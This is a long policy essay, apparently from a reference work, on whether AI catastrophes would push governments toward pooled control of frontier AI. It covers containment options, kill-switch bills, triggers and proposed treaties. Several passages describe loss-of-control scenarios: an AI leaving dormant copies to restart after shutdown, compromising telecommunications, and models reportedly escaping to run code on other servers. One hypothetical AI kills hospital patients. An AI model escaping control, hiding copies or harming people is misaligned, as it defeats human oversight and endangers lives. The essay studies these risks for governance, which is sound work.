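An uncontained AI could reduce governments' capacity to act, both through its own actions and through their efforts to stop it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that such a system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Governments could contain the AI by cutting off its access to these, but people need most of them too.

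He therefore ranks responses by severity. The mildest are closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. More severe responses are shutting down networks and cutting off computing power, in cooperation with other countries. The most severe is shutting down power and production, and accepting catastrophic damage because the alternative is worse. He warns that losing electricity could threaten life support for billions of people.

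Governments also could not safely restore services as soon as the attack stopped. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI from eliminating it. A contained AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart when the networks came back. Governments might therefore have to negotiate for weeks or months without their usual networks.

In RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three measures with worldwide reach that the United States might in theory attempt alone and at short notice. He concludes that they are unlikely to be reliable. Some would do enormous damage to services that people depend on, and one could lead other nuclear powers to think they were under attack. He argues that countries need to plan together beforehand and, above all, prevent such a situation.

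Governments would also struggle to trust their communications with each other. In one of the four RAND exercises described earlier, participants pointed out that the AI agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications. A Chinese leader who received a call from the American president would then need a way to verify that the caller was real. Officials could meet in person or send couriers, but probably not fast enough to coordinate a shutdown in several countries at once.

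Smith and colleagues report that participants could not agree on what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, but others feared that crowds would smash equipment the response depended on.

This type of disaster would help pooling in one way, because governments would already be concentrating on AI. If they contained the system quickly, they would already have assembled experts, opened communication channels and shut data centres. Their capacity would suffer most in a long struggle that forced them to destroy their own infrastructure.

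### An overwhelmed society with working data centres

The most dangerous disaster would be one that exhausts governments but spares frontier AI. A severe engineered pandemic could do this, because hospitals, schools, shipping and police forces need many people to work in person. A frontier AI company needs a few thousand staff, many of whom can work from home, and much smaller crews at its data centres. It can isolate those crews on site and pay for guards, generators and medical care.

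The early months of COVID-19 were a mild version of this. In March 2020, the US government listed data centre staff among the essential workers who should keep working during lockdowns. That May, with much of the world still under restrictions, OpenAI published GPT-3, then by far the largest language model of its kind. Officials had good reasons to protect data centres, since hospitals, banks and people working at home depended on them. After a worse pandemic, officials would have the same reasons, and would also hope that AI would find treatments.

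Suppose relief work then occupied governments for two years while AI development continued at its normal pace. Under the same assumptions as before, the chance that very capable AI would arrive during those two years is about 56% on Christiano's forecast, 49% on Kokotajlo's and 19% on Erdil's. Governments might pass the point of no return with their ministries, courts and armies intact, simply because no senior official had time to deal with AI.

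Oversight would probably weaken too. Inspectors could not travel easily, and companies short of staff might hand more work to AI systems. A government that depended on those systems for medicine or logistics would hesitate to turn them off.

But this scenario requires governments to be too busy to govern AI yet still able to maintain the power, fuel and security that data centres need. That is most plausible in a long, deadly disaster that leaves infrastructure intact. Governments could also avoid this scenario with little effort, because ordering a dozen companies to stop frontier training takes far less work than vaccinating a population, provided that officials already have the authority and know where the sites are.

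### How crises enlarge the state

Many historians would expect a catastrophe to make governments stronger. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs argued that American government had grown mainly through emergencies, especially the two world wars and the Great Depression. In each, the public demanded action and officials took new powers, then gave up some of those powers afterwards, but rarely all. Federal spending rose from about 10% of national output in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, and it never returned to its 1920s level.

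Governments can stop an industry quickly. American companies built more than three million cars in 1941, but the US government ended civilian car production in February 1942, about nine weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Closing the largest AI data centres would affect far fewer workers than ending car production did.

Governments can still organize large projects and negotiate with other countries after terrible losses. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, roughly 14% of its population. It moved more than 1,500 large factories eastward in the second half of 1941, and its leaders negotiated with the United States and Britain throughout the war.

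The sociologist Charles Tilly made a similar argument about Europe, where rulers who had to pay for wars built tax offices, bureaucracies and armies. "War made the state, and the state made war," he wrote. But the states historians can study are the ones that survived. Tilly counted about 500 independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. Another sociologist, Miguel Centeno, found that wars in 19th-century Latin America often left governments with debts instead of stronger institutions, partly because these governments borrowed abroad and had little administration to build on.

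Crises tend to strengthen a state that has a working administration, can still raise money and has an enemy or task that most people agree on, and to weaken one that lacks these things or loses them at the start. The United States and China would probably still meet these conditions after most pandemics. They might not after a year without electricity, or if an AI had corrupted official communications.

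A state that gained power after a catastrophe might still not pool any of it with other states. During the Second World War, the American government stopped car production so that the factories could make tanks and aircraft, and it also built the atomic bomb. A government that seized its country's data centres after an AI catastrophe could more easily hand them to a joint authority or use them for a national AI programme. Higgs found that governments seldom return emergency powers, which suggests they would be reluctant to hand them to rivals.

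### Would frontier AI stop by itself?

A catastrophe might also halt frontier AI without any decision by governments. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC has made about 90% of those chips in recent years. A war, a pandemic or a long blackout that closed either company could stop the supply of new AI hardware almost everywhere.

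Suppliers have coped with smaller shocks better than many people expected. Two Ukrainian companies that made about half the world's neon used to print chips shut down after Russia invaded in 2022, but chipmakers kept producing by using stockpiles and other suppliers. When Taiwan's strongest earthquake in 25 years struck in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment running again within ten hours.

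Existing chips would also keep working if the supply of new ones stopped. While training Llama 3 on a cluster of 16,384 chips in 2024, Meta recorded 220 interruptions from faulty processors or their memory over 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of the chips a year at that rate, and three-quarters would still have worked after three years. Companies could keep training models on their existing chips and improving their methods.

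Electricity is the more immediate weakness. The largest AI data centres use as much power as a city, and backup generators typically have fuel for only a few days. A long grid failure would stop most frontier training, except at sites with their own power station and a secure fuel supply. Supply problems alone would therefore probably halt frontier training after a long infrastructure failure, but probably not after a pandemic.

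### A halt without an agreement

If frontier AI development stopped because societies had collapsed, governments would not have pooled control of it. A joint authority needs governments that can consent to it and verify that others comply, and a collapsed state can do neither.

Somalia is an example of the first problem. Its central government fell in 1991, and for years no one could ratify treaties on the country's behalf. It joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child only in 2015, long after almost every other state.

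The end of the Soviet Union illustrates the second. In 1994, an American team removed about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for many bombs, from a poorly protected warehouse in newly independent Kazakhstan. Abandoned AI chips would be less dangerous but much easier to move and reuse. After a collapse, the first country to restore its power supply could restart frontier training before its rivals could inspect anything.

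Kazakhstan and Russia, however, had functioning governments, and both accepted American money and help to secure nuclear material. Russia let in American specialists whom the Soviet Union would have kept out. A state that is weakened but still functioning can be more willing to accept outsiders, particularly if it needs something they can provide.

A forced halt could also give governments time to recover. In the worked example's row for a hundred million deaths, raising T, the chance that there is still time to act, from 0.2 to 0.8 lifts the chance of pooling from 2.4% to 9.6%. If C also recovered to 0.6 during the halt, the chance would be 38%. That calculation keeps willingness at 0.8 throughout the recovery, although fear of AI might well fade while people were rebuilding. Western Europe took years to pool coal and steel after 1945, even with American help.

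### How ready are governments for an AI emergency?

American capacity would be low on two of the six parts, chip records and power over data centres, even if the disaster did not reduce it. According to The Future Society's *AI Security Policy*, no US agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them. California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, but the United States has no federal plan for responding when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold.

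Participants in RAND's exercises also thought that the US government was poorly equipped to shut down infected robots, vehicles and control systems, and did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first. Private companies, some of them foreign, make and run most of these systems, so officials would need the companies' help at short notice.

Governments also have not agreed on what counts as an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no common framework for analysing a loss of control and no clear threshold for when one should trigger an emergency response. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* asks who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency and who would speak to the public while large numbers of false messages were circulating,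 and neither question has a settled answer.

In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis and relied heavily on voluntary promises by companies. It recommended giving the government emergency powers to demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models (Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*).

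China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The listing shows that officials take the danger seriously, but it is not evidence that they could contain a rogue system.

Some international bodies could act without a new treaty. Chatham House gives the example of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators and could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. Such bodies could limit the damage and keep officials in contact, though none has authority over the training of frontier AI models.

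*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms were rehearsing for the political reaction to a catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to 12 months. The companies were mainly trying to educate members of Congress, hoping to shape the laws that would follow a catastrophe. If officials have no plan ready, they may have to use one written by the industry they want to control.

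The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to shut them down. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss of control, or after an AI's unintended conduct caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. These triggers are low enough for the government to act well before a severe catastrophe.

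Representative Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill would penalize a company up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). That is at most about $600 million a month, which a large AI company might pay if it thought it was close to a decisive lead. In late November, Lieu was still trying to pass the bill before the new Congress took office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Even if it passes, an American shutdown order would not stop a Chinese laboratory or the models that people around the world have already downloaded.

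## Can preparation make a smaller incident enough?

In this reference's model, the overall chance rises far more if governments become more willing to pool after incidents that kill thousands than if they become more willing after the worst disasters. Preparation might make them more willing after a smaller incident if a workable agreement already existed when it happened. Governments could also promise to act on a stated danger sign, or respond to evidence of danger that emerges without anyone being harmed. Some campaigners want them to act now, without waiting for an incident.

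### Kingdon's policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon studied why American officials take up some problems and ignore others. His book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on interviews with people working on federal health and transport policy. In it, he argued that major change becomes possible when people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable solution, and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. The politics might be favourable because the public mood has shifted, for instance. These opportunities soon pass, so advocates, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, have to connect their solution to the problem quickly.

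A disaster directly provides only the problem. The Option Space applies Kingdon's account to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The release harmed nobody, but ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months. Thousands of researchers signed open letters about AI's risks, European lawmakers amended the EU's AI Act, and several countries set up AI safety institutes. But at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain a year later, governments agreed only to a non-binding declaration.

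Kingdon studied a single government, while pooling would need favourable politics in Washington and Beijing at the same time. If each government were open to a deal one year in four, independently of the other, both would be open only about 6% of the time. A shock that frightens both governments makes them more likely to be open at once, which is the best argument for expecting a crisis to help.

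Somebody also has to explain what happened while the public is still paying attention. One AI campaigner imagines an AI system that controls intensive-care machines and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that their deaths would minimise costs and suffering. Hospitals report the deaths one by one and blame power cuts or a faulty update. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has moved on, and some people are debating whether doctors should have kept the patients alive.

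To avoid this, some campaigners want an explanation, briefed experts and a specific policy request ready within 72 hours of an incident. But OpenAI took nine days to connect its own models to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Any explanation given by the third day would have been a guess, and a wrong guess could discredit the policy it was used to support.

### Which of the five conditions exist for AI?

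*The Option Space* compares Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, and identifies five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a warning. The table applies them to AI.

| Condition | What exists in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An existing institution | A UN dialogue, national AI testing institutes and a planned US–China incident channel | A body with technical staff and the trust of both rivals |
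| Clear attribution | Company records, and outside investigators if the company lets them in | A right for the rival country's experts to check the evidence |
| Harm across borders | Nothing yet on the scale of Chernobyl's fallout, though many countries use the same models and networks | This depends on the incident |
| Political alignment | US–China talks and a shared wish for "minimum guardrails" | Willingness in either government to slow down |
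| Available solutions | Draft treaties and detailed plans | Tested equipment for checking what data centres are doing |

Solutions are the most advanced of the five. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have written a full treaty text that would stop dangerous advances but preserve access to current, safe AI applications. Political alignment is the weakest. World leaders at the UN called for pacing and coordination in September 2026. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and added that the urgency required practical solutions. But the two governments that matter most had rejected a slowdown earlier that month.

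Some invented odds illustrate how far preparation could go. Suppose that after a moderate incident there is a 20% chance of a suitable institution, 60% of clear attribution, 70% of harm across borders, 10% of political alignment and 50% of a usable solution. If all five are necessary and independent, the chance of having them together is about 0.4%. Preparation that raised the odds of the institution, attribution and solution to 90% each would increase the combined chance about twelvefold, to 5%, but the combined chance could never exceed the 10% chance of political alignment.

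But the conditions are not independent. A government that doubts it could catch its rival cheating has a good reason to oppose a deal, and tested inspection equipment would remove that reason. If better preparation also raised the chance of political alignment to 30%, the combined chance would reach about 15%. Work on verification may therefore be worth more than its place under "solutions" suggests.

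Four cases are too few to establish that all five conditions are necessary, and The Option Space calls its list a rough map, not a predictive model. The cases also concern agreements in general rather than pooling in particular. The Montreal Protocol met most of the conditions and still left governments in charge of their own chemical industries. If the conditions were met for AI, the next incident would more plausibly lead to a binding duty to report or a first round of inspections than to pooling.

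### How a trigger works

Governments or companies could also decide how to respond before the danger appears. They would need to specify what sign will trigger the response, who will judge whether it has appeared, what action must follow, and how to decide when that action ends. The sign could be a test result, so the response could begin before anyone dies.

AI companies have tried setting triggers for action in advance. Under the policy Anthropic adopted in September 2023, a model that passed a given capability level, such as being able to help make biological weapons, required stricter safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put them in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company also hoped to use each threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act.

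Some of this worked. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its February review of the policy that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the EU had begun to require companies to publish such frameworks. Anthropic had also activated its stricter safeguards for some models in May 2025.

The thresholds did much less to create agreement about danger. Once Anthropic's models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity". It took precautions itself, but because it was uncertain about the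 risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

Anthropic then dropped the pledge to pause. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some safeguards it once envisaged, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable intelligence agencies, may be impossible for one company.

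OpenAI's trigger led to more visible action in August 2026. Its critical threshold for hacking covers a model that can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this threshold. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one type of training and new monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The Hugging Face breach was another reason for these steps.

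OpenAI took precautions because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. A treaty could use the same rule, but states would then stop more often for harmless models, and each false alarm would give them a reason to weaken the rule.

### Who decides that the danger sign has appeared?

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. Within two weeks of the Astra announcement, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that assesses whether models meet the thresholds (recounted in Bilge, 2026, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*). Even an honest company may struggle to convince others that its judgments of its own models are sound.

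Rival states face a trade-off in choosing who should judge. Suppose one in ten new models is dangerous, each government's testers flag 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and the two teams make errors independently.

| Rule for triggering a pause | Dangerous models caught | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| One government's testers decide | 90% | 50% |
| Both teams must agree | 81% | 90% |
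| Either team can trigger it | 99% | 37% |

Requiring both governments to agree produces the most believable alarms but gives each a veto. If the government with more to lose refused to confirm half of the correct alarms, the rule would catch only about 40% of dangerous models. Letting either government trigger a pause removes the veto, but a government that was behind could then use false alarms to stop its rival.

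People also disagree about whether the warning signs they set for themselves have appeared. In July 2026 a sceptical reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten promised to support some international agreements on AI if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10%, put more than 20% of workers out of a job, or created a security threat far beyond anything seen so far. The reader added that an AI that escaped and secretly copied itself onto another system would be a clear line. That month, OpenAI's models escaped and ran their own code on another company's servers. Whether that crosses the line depends on how strictly one reads "copied itself".

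### Why states might break the promise

States do not always act on a clear sign. EU rules limit budget deficits to 3% of national output, a figure that statisticians can check. Germany had pressed for strict enforcement when the euro was designed. But when Germany and France exceeded the limit, European finance ministers voted in November 2003 to suspend the disciplinary procedure against them.

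The temptation would be greater with AI, because dangerous abilities are often valuable. A government that learns its best model can break into well-defended systems has also learned that it owns a powerful weapon. It now knows who is ahead, which it did not know when it signed the agreement. Hospitals and banks may depend on the model by then, which would make a quick patch more attractive than a shutdown.

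Careful drafting can prevent a veto from blocking enforcement. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return 30 days after a formal complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. But Russia and China called the move invalid and refused to recognise the sanctions.

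AI chips might allow a stronger version. If the chips stopped working unless both governments regularly renewed permission, a pause would happen by default, and a state would have to act openly to avoid it. A government might still refuse to install such chips, or keep a secret reserve of chips without the restriction.

### Can a demonstration replace harm?

*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay about AI, begins with a blood test. The writer knew that some of their habits were unhealthy but felt fine and ignored the risk, then changed them almost immediately after a routine test at work gave a bad result. The writer had learned nothing new about the danger, but the numbers made the future feel real.

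Fiction can have a similar effect. In June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. He asked his top general whether that could happen, and the general later told him the problem was worse than Reagan thought. Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. He also watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles, but a new Soviet leader probably influenced that decision much more than the film did.

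For AI, the closest equivalent is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues that ends in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Millions of people have read it, including Vice President JD Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). But the administration he serves in still rejected a slowdown in 2026.

Staged demonstrations are easier to dismiss than real incidents. The same sceptical reader regarded the known examples of AI misbehaviour as role-play or "deliberately contrived entrapment". A demonstration would be more convincing if sceptics chose the test, the developer supplied its ordinary model, and experts from both countries could repeat the result. Even then, officials who watched an AI defeat a well-defended network might want such an AI themselves.

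How researchers present evidence also matters. In experiments on climate change, Rachit Dubey and colleagues found that people saw a greater impact when a chart showed whether a lake froze each winter than when it showed gradually rising temperatures. AI testing institutes could report whether a model can perform a specific dangerous task. A joint report twice a year might also attract more attention than a constant stream of slightly more worrying results.

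### The case for acting without a catastrophe

The machine-learning researcher David Scott Krueger argues in *Warning Shots: A Theory* that people who think only a disaster will move governments are comparing AI with the wrong precedents. He says politicians could wait for most past disasters to happen before acting without endangering themselves, but the first serious AI disaster could kill everyone, including them.

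He also thinks public concern has grown very quickly since the start of 2026, and that job losses could create pressure to stop AI even without a loss-of-control incident. He thinks the main obstacle is that people are not paying attention or do not understand the danger, and that both can change without anyone dying.

Krueger's best historical example is nuclear weapons, whose power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. But those governments responded by building the weapons, and serious talks on international control began only after Hiroshima. Leaders of nuclear states have also lived for decades with a weapon that could kill them, and most have decided that giving it up would be more dangerous than keeping it.

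A reader replied to Krueger that many beliefs are emotional and hard to change with history or abstract predictions. The reader thought people need something visceral, though not necessarily a real disaster, and suggested detailed scenarios, films and even a video game. People's experience with ChatGPT supports this view, since using it changed many people's expectations of AI when years of forecasts had not.

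Rivals have sometimes agreed on strict rules without a disaster. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, which bans military bases there and lets each party inspect the others' stations at any time. In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. Neither agreement required its members to give up much. The Option Space predicts that agreement on AI will be harder to reach because companies compete, governments increasingly treat AI as a security matter, and opinion is polarised.

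### Miotti's call for a ban

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, *Time*, September 2026). He argues for an international treaty because no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity (*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, 2026).

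A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, applies the same reasoning to Britain. The country's AI Security Institute can test models only with the companies' consent, so the commentary recommends that Britain prohibit superintelligence within its borders and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere. Britain would not have to wait for the United States and China to act first, but a ban without them would not stop the companies most likely to build superintelligence.

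The claim that no state would benefit is true if nobody can control superintelligence. A government that expects to control it will disagree, so the campaign depends on persuading leaders that nobody can control it.

Lawmakers would also have to define what they were banning. The definition in Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed US ban on superintelligence may be too broad. The bill's own sponsors describe existing systems in terms that would make them illegal, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). A narrower definition would avoid this but might let developers build systems that fall just short of the banned ones.

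### Plan A

In July 2026, Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a detailed alternative that would delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). *AI 2040* presents this plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. The scenario assumes that the United States makes wise choices but that other countries pursue their own interests.

Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. The planners think this would cover about 98.5% of existing chips. They estimate that a secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.

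Both countries would then raise a shared ceiling on AI abilities. In the mid-2030s they would pause once AI was about as capable as the best humans, and use it to work on making more powerful AI safe. The companies would remain in business, and each government would regulate its own. Plan A is therefore a system of agreed limits with inspection. But since neither country could raise the ceiling alone, the plan comes close to pooling the most important decision, which is how capable AI may become.

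Kokotajlo wants the deal to be reversible. If it collapsed after several years, both countries would have far more computing power than before and could race faster. He therefore wants them to destroy the data centres built since the deal began if it collapses. That is another promise triggered by a future event, and a country leaving the deal would have a strong incentive to break it.

Plan A also depends on warnings. In the scenario, American leaders negotiate after several "Mythos moments", named after an Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed officials in 2026. These moments are frightening advances rather than disasters, so the plan is compatible with Krueger's view. But it assumes that governments respond to near misses.

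Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 4–17% that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's.

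One reader of the announcement thinks that if politicians came to believe AI was this dangerous, they might simply take over the AI companies, which would be popular and would not require a deal with China. That would produce the concentrated national programme that Plan A tries to avoid.

### Is it wrong to hope for a warning shot?

Some advocates openly hope for a smaller incident. The Option Space quotes John Sherman, formerly of the Center for AI Safety, saying, "I hope something bad happens, and it's undeniable that AI caused it." Other campaigners find this callous, since they aim to prevent such disasters. This hope can also make people passive, because someone who expects a disaster to change minds has less reason to collect signatures.

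People can prepare for a disaster without hoping for one, and much of the work is useful even if no disaster comes. But preparing and hoping can lead to different choices. A campaigner who expects a crisis may reject a modest law today in the hope of a stronger one later. If the crisis never comes, or comes too late, the country will have neither law.

Campaigners can reduce the risk of raising false alarms by stating in advance which events would worry them and how much. If they then called one incident a minor failure and another an emergency, other people could check whether the campaigners had applied the same standard to both.

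### Rules made in a panic

Frightened governments may regulate the wrong thing, such as police robots instead of the AI development behind them. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, governments often respond to a crisis by adopting policies that are ready and look easy.

A hasty response can even do more harm than the accident. After Fukushima, Germany closed reactors and burned more coal. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in a 2019 working paper that the resulting air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The model cited earlier predicts 130 cancer deaths in total from Fukushima's radiation.

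AI rules also go out of date quickly. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover ordinary models from small firms. Some earlier thresholds also missed a new generation of reasoning models because the people who set them did not anticipate how companies would train such models. Ball would regulate the leading companies instead of individual models.

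Preparation is a partial answer, since drafters with more time can test a rule on past incidents and on harmless systems. Emergency rules could also expire unless legislators renewed them, but that safeguard is weak on its own. Congress set several of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent in 2006.

### A monopoly created in a hurry

A joint authority would hold extraordinary power. Ball argues that a ban on superintelligence until someone proves it safe would lead to a single approved institution for building it, because nobody could prove that without building it. Governments already have armies and police, and such an institution would give a group of them sole control of the most powerful technology ever made. According to Marketing AI Institute, he calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

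The objection applies most strongly to a joint laboratory. An authority that only licenses and inspects would not own a superintelligence, though it could still abuse its position. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked who would set Plan A's ceiling and what would stop them from keeping AI scarce for their own profit. Officials with secret police powers could also use the search for hidden data centres as a pretext to target political opponents.

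The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, think part of this conflict is unavoidable. They argue that guarding against superintelligence means concentrating control over AI, when that control needs to be spread out to guard against people who misuse AI to dominate others.

Supporters of international control mostly accept that it could lead to authoritarian abuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge some risk but consider it smaller than on the current path, where one company or government could win the AI race and answer to nobody. Kokotajlo opposes a monopoly and would not create a single global regulator. He wants companies to publish how they train their models, and other companies and countries to catch up with the leaders. Ball prefers several private bodies, licensed by government, to certify AI companies that choose to join. Competition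 would limit each body's power, but these bodies could not restrain a rival state's programme.

The rules of a joint authority could also make it easier to stop a training run than to start one. Any major member might be able to halt a run for 30 days, while approving one would require broad agreement. This would protect the other members from a faction that wanted to use the authority to build a system for itself. It would also let a single member delay useful work to extract concessions, so the rules would need to limit how often each member could halt a run.

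A draft agreement written before an emergency could settle who appoints the inspectors, who can overrule them and how members can dissolve the authority, while no government yet knows whether it will be giving orders or receiving them. Negotiators working during an emergency would be tempted to leave out these details and trust whoever was in charge.
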